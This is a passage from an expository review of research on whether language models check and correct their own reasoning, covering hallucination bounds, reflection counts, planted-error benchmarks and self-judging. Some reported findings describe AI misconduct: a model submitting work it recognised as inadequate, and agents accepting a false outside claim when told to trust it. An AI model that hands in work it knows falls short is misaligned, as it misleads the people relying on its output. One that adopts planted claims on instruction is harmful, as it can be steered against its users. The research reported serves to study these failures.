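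*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect some failures. A transformer's forward pass has the same depth however long the question is. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach, and proves that no training method can lift a transformer above it unless the model writes a chain whose content its answer depends on. One test task was to combine a long series of rearrangements of five objects. Small models that wrote down the running result solved it at every length tested, but accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers erased the chain.

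Many tasks don't need that depth. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), ordinary models limited to 32 tokens per answer still scored between 68% and 95% on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and ARC. Training could plausibly make answers to questions like these both fast and reliable, but it could not do so for tasks above the ceiling.

However, He and colleagues' theorem shows a need for written steps, not for a check. A checker that gives its verdict in one pass also faces a depth limit if it is given only the question and the final answer. Checking is much easier if it is also given the written steps, because it can test them all in parallel, each against the one before it.

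### Why a well-trained generator still makes errors

Checking would be pointless if a model never made errors, but ordinary pretraining doesn't produce such a model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this by linking a model's errors in generating text to its errors in judging whether text is valid.

They divide all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The generation error rate, err, is the probability that a base model's output falls in E. For the judging task, half of the examples come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and half are random picks from E. The base model itself acts as the judge, accepting an output if it assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of examples that it misjudges (iiv stands for "Is-It-Valid"), then

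err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often accepted outputs occur in the training text and how often the model produces them.

The proof considers separately what happens when the judge accepts errors and when it rejects valid text. Suppose it accepts a tenth of all possible errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model must generate them at least a tenth of the time. Now suppose it rejects a tenth of the valid training text. Accepted outputs then make up 90% of that text, and a calibrated model produces them about 90% of the time. The other 10% of its output must be low-probability outputs. If errors far outnumber valid outputs, valid outputs can account for only a little of this 10%, so most of it must be wrong. The factor of 2 arises because half of the examples in err_iiv are valid and half are errors,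 so each kind of misjudgment counts for only half.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". A calibrated model that misjudges whether such replies are valid 20% of the time will give a wrong date at least 0.40 − 2/364, or about 39%, of the time. Kalai and colleagues also show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

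The assumption of error-free training text makes the result stronger, because real text contains mistakes that a model can copy. The calibration assumption is more restrictive. Pretraining tends to make a base model calibrated, but post-training can undo this, and Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". Some errors also disappear with a better model. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

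The theorem supports premise 2 for base models, but it doesn't establish premise 3. The proof uses the generator itself as the judge, and it misjudges birthdays because the information was missing from its training data. A second check by the same model would have the same problem. A separate checker could help by looking up the date, or by detecting that the model is unsure and withholding the answer.

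Withholding answers can lower a model's average score under the usual scoring, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know". If the model in the earlier example says "I don't know" whenever the selective checker rejects its answer, its average score falls from 0.60 to 0.54. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring teaches models to guess, and they propose penalties for wrong answers. With a three-point penalty, the model scores 0.60 − 3 × 0.40 = −0.60 without the check and 0.54 − 3 × 0.16 = 0.06 with it. The check is therefore useful where wrong answers do serious harm, as in a pharmacy, but not in a quiz that doesn't penalize them.

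### Whether intelligence requires two processes

Riedmiller's master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence* (2025), identifies System 1 with neural networks, which learn patterns from data, and System 2 with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules. Riedmiller sets three requirements for an intelligent reasoner and argues that neither kind of system meets all three alone.

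The first requirement is to solve any solvable problem exactly, given unlimited time and memory. A symbolic program can do this if it has the right method, but a single forward pass can't. The second is to find the best answer available in limited time, where exact methods often fail. In one of her examples, someone wants to collect every candy bar sold in a country while visiting as few shops as possible. On her simplified count, an exact search takes about 10³⁰ steps for 100 candy bars, while a shortcut that gives a less efficient route takes 10,000. Reasoners need good shortcuts, and she argues that neural networks are better at learning them. The third requirement is to learn a general rule from limited data, using patterns to find possible rules and explicit reasoning to eliminate the bad ones.

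The first requirement is the weak point. Riedmiller acknowledges that, in theory, a language model using chain of thought can carry out any computation. She doubts that this works in practice, citing studies in which models wrote faulty steps before right answers or failed on long puzzles, and she concedes that a definite answer needs better theory. But failures of particular models can't show that every neural network needs a symbolic partner. Even if the thesis is right, it means that a reasoner needs both quick guesses and exact step-by-step work, and neither has to involve testing a finished answer.

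One of her examples does involve such a test, in a system for solving visual puzzles. A language model proposed short programs that might turn each example grid into its solution. The computer ran every program on the examples and rejected those that gave the wrong grid. If no program passed within the time allowed, the language model guessed the answer directly. The programs did better at exact operations such as counting, and the guesses did better at completing patterns. Because the two methods tended to solve different puzzles, combining them worked better than using either alone.

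## Whether a reasoning model's second look is a check

A reasoning model may reach the right answer directly, or it may reach a wrong answer first, find the error and correct it. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two. A long trace full of "wait" and "let me double-check" might contain a working check, or it might just add text around an answer that was never going to change. To find out, researchers have to locate where in the trace the right answer first appears.

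### Intuitive errors in older models

The same ambiguity came up before reasoning models existed. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote 150 new puzzles similar to the bat-and-ball problem and gave them to people and to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. The smallest models mostly gave evasive or senseless answers. Larger ones handled the wording well enough to give the intuitive but wrong answer, and GPT-3-davinci-003 did so more often than people did.

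| | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% | 2% |

ChatGPT-4 wrote out intermediate steps for most of the puzzles, but it still got 88% right when the researchers told it to give the shortest possible answer and it wrote no steps. Most of the improvement over GPT-3 therefore came from better immediate answers. Exposure to similar puzzles may explain part of the improvement. On puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, GPT-3-davinci-003 went from 0% to 78% right after the researchers showed it 30 solved examples.

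In *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, Reese (2023) quotes Kosinski as saying that these models had no "internal reasoning loops", so any slow work had to happen in the text they wrote.

### What happens after a first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion weights. Each model produced 3,427 traces on 1,318 problems from five mathematics benchmarks. The researchers then processed the traces in three steps:

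1. Another language model read each trace line by line and recorded every line that gave an answer to the problem, or a value one trivial step away from an answer. Its instructions told it not to solve the problem or judge the answers.
2. A program compared each recorded answer with the known solution.
3. The researchers treated the stretch from one answer to the next as one reflection and classified it by what happened to the answer.

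A confirmatory reflection keeps the previous answer, whether right or wrong. A corrective reflection replaces a wrong answer with the right one. Suppose the right answer is 15, and a model first answers 12, then reflects three times and gives 12, 15 and 15. The first and third reflections are confirmatory, and the second is corrective. A reflection can also replace one wrong answer with another, or replace a right answer with a wrong one.

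Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. Reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks for four of the models. The last column divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong.

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it | Net share of wrong first answers repaired |
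|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 7,918 | 3,305 | 19% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3,763 | 1,005 | 15% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 9,465 | 6,477 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 7,189 | 3,114 | 14% |

The 90% figure understates how useful reflections are. Even a perfect checker would confirm 81% of Qwen3-8B's first answers, because 81% are right. The share of wrong answers that reflections correct is more informative. It is about one in six, after subtracting the right answers that reflections made wrong (last column).

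The averages also combine very different results across benchmarks. Qwen3-8B's reflections corrected a net two thirds of its wrong first answers on MATH500, the easiest benchmark, but only 9% on the 2025 AIME and 2% on the 2024 AIME. The whole gain on MATH500 was 26 problems, and some of the recorded corrections may be measurement errors. Human reviewers checked 426 of the recorded answers and judged that about 6% had been extracted incorrectly. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate value for an answer, an ordinary solution can look like a correction.

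Kang and colleagues also tried stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as it had written a first answer. The model used 29.9% fewer tokens and lost 3.8 points of accuracy, close to the 3.5 points in the table. When they allowed further answers on problems that a small classifier flagged as likely to need more than one attempt, the model used 24.5% fewer tokens and lost 2.9 points.

To find out why models trained on long traces do so well if reflections change so few answers, Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on traces that they had cut short. Every trace reached the right answer and repeated it several times. They made six training sets by cutting the traces after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflections covered only half as many problems as the set with the fewest.

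Models trained on the traces with the most reflections scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the traces with the fewest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the difference and reflections for 0.3. When the traces came from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Qwen3-8B, first answers accounted for a smaller share, 2.65 of 3.8 points. Reinforcement learning also mainly improved first answers. In one 7-billion-parameter model, it raised their accuracy by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflections by 0.1.

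Kang and colleagues suggest that training on several routes to the same answer makes a model better at solving problems, but apparently not at correcting itself. Even when they filled the training set with traces in which a reflection had fixed a wrong answer, the models followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4% to 5% of the time, no more often than models trained without such traces. A model that writes long traces may therefore be more accurate without being any better at checking its answers.

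### Checks before the first answer

Kang and colleagues start counting at the first complete answer, so they leave out any errors the model corrects before that. Those corrections involve checking too, just as a person adding a column of figures checks their work by going back over a doubtful carry.

To study these smaller checks, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, turned 1,260 traces on mathematics, science and debate questions into networks showing which earlier step each step built on, checked or contradicted. Reasoning models checked a recent step 19.1 times per trace on average and a whole solution 6.1 times. When a model explicitly corrected a step, a language model judge rated 84% of the replacements valid, compared with 64% of the originals. The replacements also contributed to a correct final answer more often (20% against 5%).

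These checks improve the reasoning, though the same figures imply that the models overruled many valid steps. The remarks in a trace are also some indication of whether a step is correct. In mathematics and science, 78% of steps with an approving remark were correct, compared with 46% of those with a disapproving one.

Only 14.4% of the faulty steps that Lee and colleagues found in reasoning models led to a wrong final answer. The rest did not, mostly because the models had dropped that line of work. Dropping a bad line of work achieves part of what checking is for, even if the model never identifies the mistake in its trace.

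Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, found less benefit from rechecking. They used GPT-5 to identify passages in which a model rechecked an intermediate result, and 85% to 95% of these rechecks only confirmed it. They then trained a small program to recognize the sentence that opens a recheck and insert a line saying the result needed no further checking. Inserting this line at every detected recheck lowered three models' scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average and shortened their reasoning traces by 11% to 13%. Some rechecks went ahead despite the line, so rechecking may contribute somewhat more to the scores than this drop indicates.

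Long and colleagues also tried suppressing only the rechecks that seemed unnecessary. For each one, the program looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in a store of past traces and suppressed the new one if more than 80% of those had only confirmed a result. This shortened the traces by 8% to 9% and changed average accuracy by less than one point in either direction. About three in ten of the stored rechecks had found an error, far more than in the main count. How often rechecks find errors evidently depends a good deal on the problems and on how researchers select and label the rechecks.

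The word "wait" does not reliably show that a model is checking its work, although Li and colleagues' survey treated it as a sign of checking. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models tend to give the first word of a reflection a lower probability when the reflection only affirms earlier work. Blocking "wait" whenever its probability was low shortened the reasoning traces of five models by 8% to 19% and left accuracy nearly unchanged.

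### Whether models check when they need to

A model that checked when it needed to would check most on the problems it was most likely to get wrong. Six of the eight models in Kang and colleagues' study did the opposite by one measure, giving more candidate answers per problem on MATH500 than on the much harder AIME. DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 6.3 candidates on MATH500 and 3.0 on the 2025 AIME. It wrote more tokens of reflection on the AIME (3,558 against 2,194), but they made up less than a quarter of the trace, compared with about half on MATH500. This may be partly because a model can solve an easy problem again in a few lines.

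It is harder to explain why models overlook faults that they can find when asked. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number. The model had to produce its own estimate. In some versions, one source supported its figure with a statistic that could not be true. For example, an analyst reported a customer retention rate of 75% from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The margin for a sample of that size should be about

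1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points either way. The analyst's margin of 0.03 points is nearly 60 times too small.

When Pradhan and Goley asked for a statistical review of this claim alone, every model identified the specific fault at least 95% of the time. In the thread, the false precision did the analyst little harm. They measured a source's pull on the model's estimate as

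pull = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the source's figure and c is the average of the other sources. A pull of 0 means that the model went with the others, and a pull of 1 that it adopted the source's figure. Across the three scenarios they tested, when no other source agreed with the one under test, its pull on Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 0.48 and 0.58.

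Five of the models had readable traces. They questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of those traces, then went on to endorse the source in roughly half to three quarters of those cases. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious and then estimated 52% to 55%. The analyst had said 49% and the others about 82%, so the model's estimate was 0.82 to 0.91 of the way from the others' figure to that of the source it had just doubted.

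The models found faults less consistently than this example suggests. In a marketing scenario, where the fault was in a specialized statistical test, no model identified it more than 23% of the time. The models also criticized every valid claim that they reviewed alone, so as checkers that simply accept or reject, they would have had a false rejection rate of 100%.

Asking the models to think critically about all the sources changed almost nothing. A checklist of the exact tests to run reduced the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.45, but it also reduced the influence of valid ones by 0.30. Pradhan and Goley describe the result as blanket skepticism. That description fits GPT-5.4 less well, since the reductions were 0.22 for impossible statistics and 0.04 for valid ones. However, writing such a checklist requires already knowing what the fault will be.

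Pradhan and Goley also examined two open models with probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. The probes could distinguish valid from impossible statistics when the claim stood alone, but did little better than chance when the claim appeared in the thread. This suggests that the models usually didn't check the claim in the thread, rather than checking it and ignoring the result, although they may have represented the result in a form the probes couldn't read.

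This experiment concerns checking what a model reads rather than what it has written, but the gap between having an ability and using it is relevant to both. Hagendorff and colleagues had found a simple version of that gap in GPT-3-davinci-003. They asked questions containing a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (the Ark was Noah's). The model gave the expected wrong answer 72% of the time, even though it could answer separate questions about the relevant facts correctly. Telling it to check for invalid assumptions raised its share of right answers from 18% to 54%.

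Recent models can benefit from a longer reasoning trace when the task itself is to check something. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested how well models check citations. GPT-5.4's recall on hard cases (the share of relevant cases it picked out) was 64% without reasoning and 82% with it, while its false-positive rate stayed at about 14%.

A model can also reach the right verdict and not act on it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) sorts the failures of AI agents by cause. In one part of the benchmark, 45% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures were errors of self-assessment. Typically, the model recognized that it couldn't complete the task but submitted its work anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated its output as adequate despite evidence that it wasn't. GPT-5.4 tended to fail by confidently pursuing the wrong goal from the start.

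These results come from models released in late 2025 and 2026, while the models Kang and colleagues studied date from 2025 or earlier and are mostly small. Researchers outside OpenAI can't repeat the count of reflections on GPT-5.4 because the company doesn't release the model's raw traces. They have to infer checking in such models from behavior.

### Learning when to reason

People start to check when an answer feels doubtful, but the user or developer often sets a language model's amount of reasoning in advance. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, compared the no-reasoning and high-reasoning settings of six recent models. They ran 3,600 shopping agents in a simulated online grocery store, where some saw a preselected product and others saw a cue based on social influence. More reasoning weakened the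 effect of the preselected product but strengthened the effect of the social cue. If the additional reasoning had been a general check on outside influence, both effects should have weakened.

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, trained a small model to decide for itself whether to reason and for how long. They first recorded how often a reference model solved each training question and how many tokens it used. During training, right answers earned a reward plus a bonus for brevity. An answer given without a trace got the full bonus, and one with a trace got the fraction

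λ = exp(−Tα/τ)

where T is the length of the response in tokens, τ is the reference model's average length on that question, and α is 0.9 times its success rate. If the reference model always solves a question, a response of average length keeps e^(−0.9), or about 41%, of the bonus. If it succeeds one time in ten, the same length keeps about 91%. Long reasoning is therefore expensive on easy questions and nearly free on hard ones.

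The trained model wrote a trace for about 20% of the easiest MATH500 problems and over 70% of the hardest. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 46% to 56%, while it used 27.9% fewer tokens. It wrote a trace for every AIME problem, so the saving came from shorter traces. A larger version used more tokens on the AIME than before.

Deciding when to reason differs from deciding when to check. Shim and colleagues' model decides before it has an answer, based on how hard the question seems, but fluent mistakes are most dangerous on questions that seem easy, such as the bat-and-ball puzzle. If such puzzles were in the training set, the reference model's failures on them would label them as hard and encourage longer reasoning, but a new kind of trap would still look easy. Shim and colleagues tested only questions whose answers a program can verify.

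### Reasoning failures as saved effort

Some failures of reasoning models look like giving up. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The reasoning traces grew longer up to about seven or eight discs, then became shorter, even though the models had tokens to spare. Accuracy on the largest puzzles fell to zero.

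Gorelik (2025), in *Not an Illusion but a Manifestation*, interprets the shorter traces as saved effort. When people try to remember a list of digits, their pupils widen as the list grows, then narrow once it is longer than they can remember. Gorelik suggests that people withdraw effort when a task overwhelms them, and that reasoning models similarly shorten their reasoning on problems they are unlikely to solve. He presents this as a hypothesis, proposes experiments to test it, and describes the similarity as functional rather than literal.

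But two curves can have the same shape for different reasons. Traces might get shorter because training rarely rewarded very long ones, or because people usually abbreviate long lists in the text models learn from. Gorelik himself cites a critique by Lawsen, who pointed out that some models had written that they were stopping to keep the answer short, and that some of the other puzzles in the study had no solution. A later replication corrected such flaws and found that models still struggled with the larger puzzles. That result needs explaining, but it doesn't show that the models were economizing.

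Gorelik predicts that periods of rest could restore a model's performance, as they do for a tired person. A pause alone can't do this, because it changes neither the model's weights nor the text so far. An easy task in between would change the text, but any improvement could then come from the new prompt rather than from rest.

Kang and colleagues' results also fit poorly with Gorelik's account. A system that conserved effort would be unlikely to write six or seven answers to an easy problem it had solved on the first attempt. If Gorelik is right, that is also bad for verification, because models would cut back on slow work on the problems they are most likely to get wrong.

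### The reasoning trace and the five conditions

The table applies the five conditions for slow verification to checks of single steps and to reflections on a complete answer.

| Condition | Checks during the working | Reflections after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate that the checker can reject | Only in part, since they test a step and not a complete answer | Yes, though rejection is rare |
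| Standard is a rule or evidence | Often in mathematics, where the model can recalculate | The same, but a reflection may also just restate the answer |
| Starts when needed | Unreliably, and many rechecks are unnecessary | No, most models give more answers to easy problems |
| Errors differ from generation | Partly, for slips in calculation | Doubtful when the model has misread the problem |
| Verdict changes the output | Often, when the model explicitly corrects a step | Sometimes, but a model may submit work that it has judged inadequate |

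The fourth condition is the hardest to judge from traces. The same weights produce the answer and the reflection, and the model can see its earlier working when it reflects. When a reflection confirms a wrong answer, the trace usually doesn't show whether the model was unable to see the mistake or never looked for it. Experimenters can distinguish the two more clearly if they know where the mistake is, for example because they inserted it.

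## Whether a model can catch its own mistakes

A model may fail to correct its own mistake because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. Similarly, a person who writes that 7 × 8 is 54 may believe it, or may know the answer is 56 but not have checked. If the model lacks the knowledge, a second look by the same model won't help, and the information has to come from somewhere else. But a different prompt or different training may be enough if the model has the knowledge.

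### Reviewing an answer without outside help

The best-known negative result predates reasoning models. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had four models answer questions, review their answers for problems, and then answer again with the reviews in the prompt. The models got no hint about whether their first answers were right. The table shows the percentage of right answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

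| Model | GSM8K: first answer | After one review | After two | CommonSenseQA: first answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Every score fell. Each score except GPT-3.5's is based on 200 questions, so GPT-4-Turbo's final losses amount to only two or three questions. GPT-3.5 did so badly on CommonSenseQA because it often switched from a right answer to a wrong option that also seemed relevant.

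Earlier studies had reported gains from this procedure, but they used the known solutions to stop it as soon as an answer was right. This is equivalent to having a checker that catches every wrong answer and never rejects a right one. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, correcting 57% of its wrong answers in up to two attempts. Two different random guesses among the four other options would have corrected 50%.

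Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) objected that the result depended partly on the wording of the request, because asking a model to "find problems" suggests that there are some. In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a snake in tall grass would be found in a field, but switched to a tropical forest when asked to find problems and improve the answer. With neutral wording and no randomness in the choice of tokens, having GPT-3.5 review its answers raised its accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 75.92% to between 76.00% and 76.49%, or one to seven more right answers on a test of 1,221 questions. Neutral wording removed the harm in this case, but the gain hardly justifies two more calls to the model.

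These results describe models that reviewed their work only when asked, in a separate turn. Reasoning models go back over their work unprompted, and their training rewards correct final answers, so the "yet" in the paper's title was apt. The paper's advice on fair testing still holds. Researchers should withhold the known solution from the model and compare self-review with other uses of the same computing time. For example, copies of GPT-3.5 that debated each GSM8K problem over nine responses got 83.0% right, while a majority vote over nine independent answers got 88.2%.

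### The same error in two places

A fall in accuracy doesn't show which of the two failures caused it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates them by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the wrong answer appears in the model's own reply, as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply must have had the knowledge to correct both.

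Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − P(right | error in the model's reply) / P(right | same error in the user's message)

where P is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer. A blind spot of 0 means that the error's position makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never recovers from the error in its own reply. On the simplest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of the errors in the user's message and 42.7% of those in its own reply, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%. Its average over three sets of questions was 41.4%. For 14 open models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5%. The table shows how often those 14 models reached the right answer.

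| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own reply | Error in its own reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial, such as 1 + 1 | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School mathematics | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics, with errors taken from real model output | 62% | 20% | 50% |

The last column gives the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, which cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about the question, so the models must already have had most of what they needed to correct the error. But it does hint that something is wrong, and every question in the benchmark comes with an error. A model that dropped its answer and started again at every "Wait" would do well on this benchmark, which doesn't measure whether it would also drop right answers.

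Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training examples. People who write or rate model replies prefer polished ones, so the examples rarely show anyone making a mistake and fixing it. In several widely used collections of ordinary replies, the median example contains no correction markers such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two collections generated by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%, although over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics. On school mathematics, the model's recovery from errors in its own reply rose from 2% to 36%, while its recovery from errors in the user's message fell from 65% to 56%. That fall also makes the blind spot smaller, so the 76.0% figure slightly overstates the improvement.

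Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some had none. The clearest case is Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without a reasoning trace using the same weights. The model recovered from 4.5% of errors in its own reply without a trace and 89.4% with one. Adding "Wait" to the version without a trace raised its recovery rate to 79.3%.

The position of the error also affects the network's internal activity. Tsui measured the average difference in this activity between the two versions in two models with 7 to 8 billion weights. When Tsui subtracted a multiple of that difference while Llama 3.1 8B processed an error in its own reply, the model's recovery on school mathematics rose from 2% to 26%. A random change of the same size had no effect. The word "Wait" hardly altered this part of the activity, so it seems to work by a different mechanism.

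Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a similar test on AI agents. They planted a wrong claim in an agent's reasoning and asked the agent to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool output or a memory entry. Llama 3.3 70B explicitly rejected a false sum in none of 30 cases when the sum appeared only in its own reasoning, and in 87% when it also appeared as a memory entry. The change was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, with gains of 23 to 93 percentage points.

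Repeating a claim also shows the agent where to look, which is part of checking. Chen and colleagues found that setting the claim apart with brackets or tags accounted for some of the effect, and labelling its source accounted for more. The agents often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so relabelling the claim made errors visible without raising accuracy. That can still help, for example, a person reviewing an agent's reasoning. However, someone could also exploit the same trust in labels. By default the agents adopted a wrong claim from outside at most 3.3% of the time, but a single instruction to trust it without checking removed this resistance.

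### Recovery from planted errors

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew a more hopeful conclusion from similar experiments in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They let seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then altered this opening, for instance by changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, the altered text gave a worker's overtime rate as 1.5 times her normal pay. Llama 3.3 70B used that figure, then wrote that the problem gave a rate of 1.2 and corrected the calculation.

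How often this happened depended heavily on the model. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell only from 96% to 89%. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B fell from about 95% to just over 40%, and the three smallest models fell from around 90% to around 10%. QwQ 32B, an early reasoning model, got 66% right when it continued its own altered opening but 24% when it continued one written by a different model. Silver and colleagues suggest that its training tied self-correction to a particular style of writing.

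These figures fit Tsui's. Silver and colleagues emphasize that ordinary models sometimes recover from mistakes, while Tsui focuses on how much less often they recover than they could. Both sets of results suggest that reasoning training strengthens an ability the models already have.

A model that corrects a mistake doesn't always show the correction in its text. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning traces of four small reasoning models. In one trace, the error carried through to a result of $20, but the model still gave the right final answer, $18. Three versions of DeepSeek-R1 recovered silently in this way on 55% to 78% of the school mathematics problems, and corrected the error in the trace on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in the trace far more often, on 43% of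 the problems.

Phan and colleagues tested whether the models had ignored the faulty trace and solved the problem again, or remembered the answer from training. They hid the question, leaving only the corrupted trace, and separately tried new problems that no model could have seen. Silent recovery persisted in both cases. They then subtracted the models' average internal activity in ordinary runs from their activity in runs with a silent recovery. Adding this difference to the models' activity made them better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. The models therefore seem to carry some signal that a step is wrong, even when the trace contains no mention of it.

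### Planted errors and natural ones

These abilities mostly disappear when the errors are the model's own. Tsui collected wrong answers that three models with 7 to 8 billion weights had given, and put them in the user's message. The models then reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. For the other 90% or so, we can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or again failed to use it.

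Phan and colleagues found much the same in reasoning models. When they planted no errors, the models reached a right answer after a wrong trace in at most 1.9% of all problems. Wrong traces were rare, so the share of them that ended in a right answer is a fairer measure. On school mathematics, that share works out at 5% to 11%, compared with more than half when errors were planted.

The difference probably comes from how the errors arise. Experimenters usually take a problem that the model can usually solve and plant a mistake that it would hardly ever make. A natural mistake is one that the model assigned enough probability to write. Checking for planted errors is therefore like proofreading someone else's work, even when the error is in the model's own reply. In the earlier formula for the detection rate, d = (1 − s)d₀, s is the share of errors that the generator and checker have in common.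 This share is close to zero for a planted slip like 3 + 4 = 6, but it may be close to one for natural errors. An internal signal that responds to an odd line may not respond to one that the model assigned a high probability.

Stronger models may not be better at correcting their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own mistakes 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper suggests this is because a stronger model no longer makes the shallow errors that are easy to fix.

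Experiments with planted errors are still the best evidence that models can fail to use knowledge they have. But the 64.5% blind spot was measured in a controlled experiment, as Tsui points out, and does not estimate how many everyday mistakes a model could catch if it checked for them.

### A check that could refute the answer

Jin and colleagues' study of medical images used only natural errors. Six open models answered questions about images from five collections, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Their verdicts were wrong 48.5% of the time, and false acceptances were more common than false rejections in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and collection.

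Jin and colleagues found that each model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high, depending on the model, even after the researchers adjusted for some models accepting more answers in general and some errors being easier to miss. For example, if a model accepts 60% of another model's wrong answers (odds of 1.5 to 1), it would accept 78% of its own (3.5 to 1) at the low end of that range and 93% (12.8 to 1) at the high end.

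Two obvious remedies failed. The first was to make sure the model looks at the image. When the researchers swapped the image for a similar one, the model still accepted 66% of the wrong answers it had accepted before and 70% of the right ones, so reliance on the image didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The second was to have the model solve the problem again without seeing its first answer, but it usually made the same mistake. A check that accepted an answer when the two attempts agreed let through 83% to 95% of wrong answers, more than the plain check did.

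The more specific check mentioned earlier worked better. The same model carries out its four steps in fresh conversations:

1. The model answers the question without seeing the candidate, which yields a rival answer.
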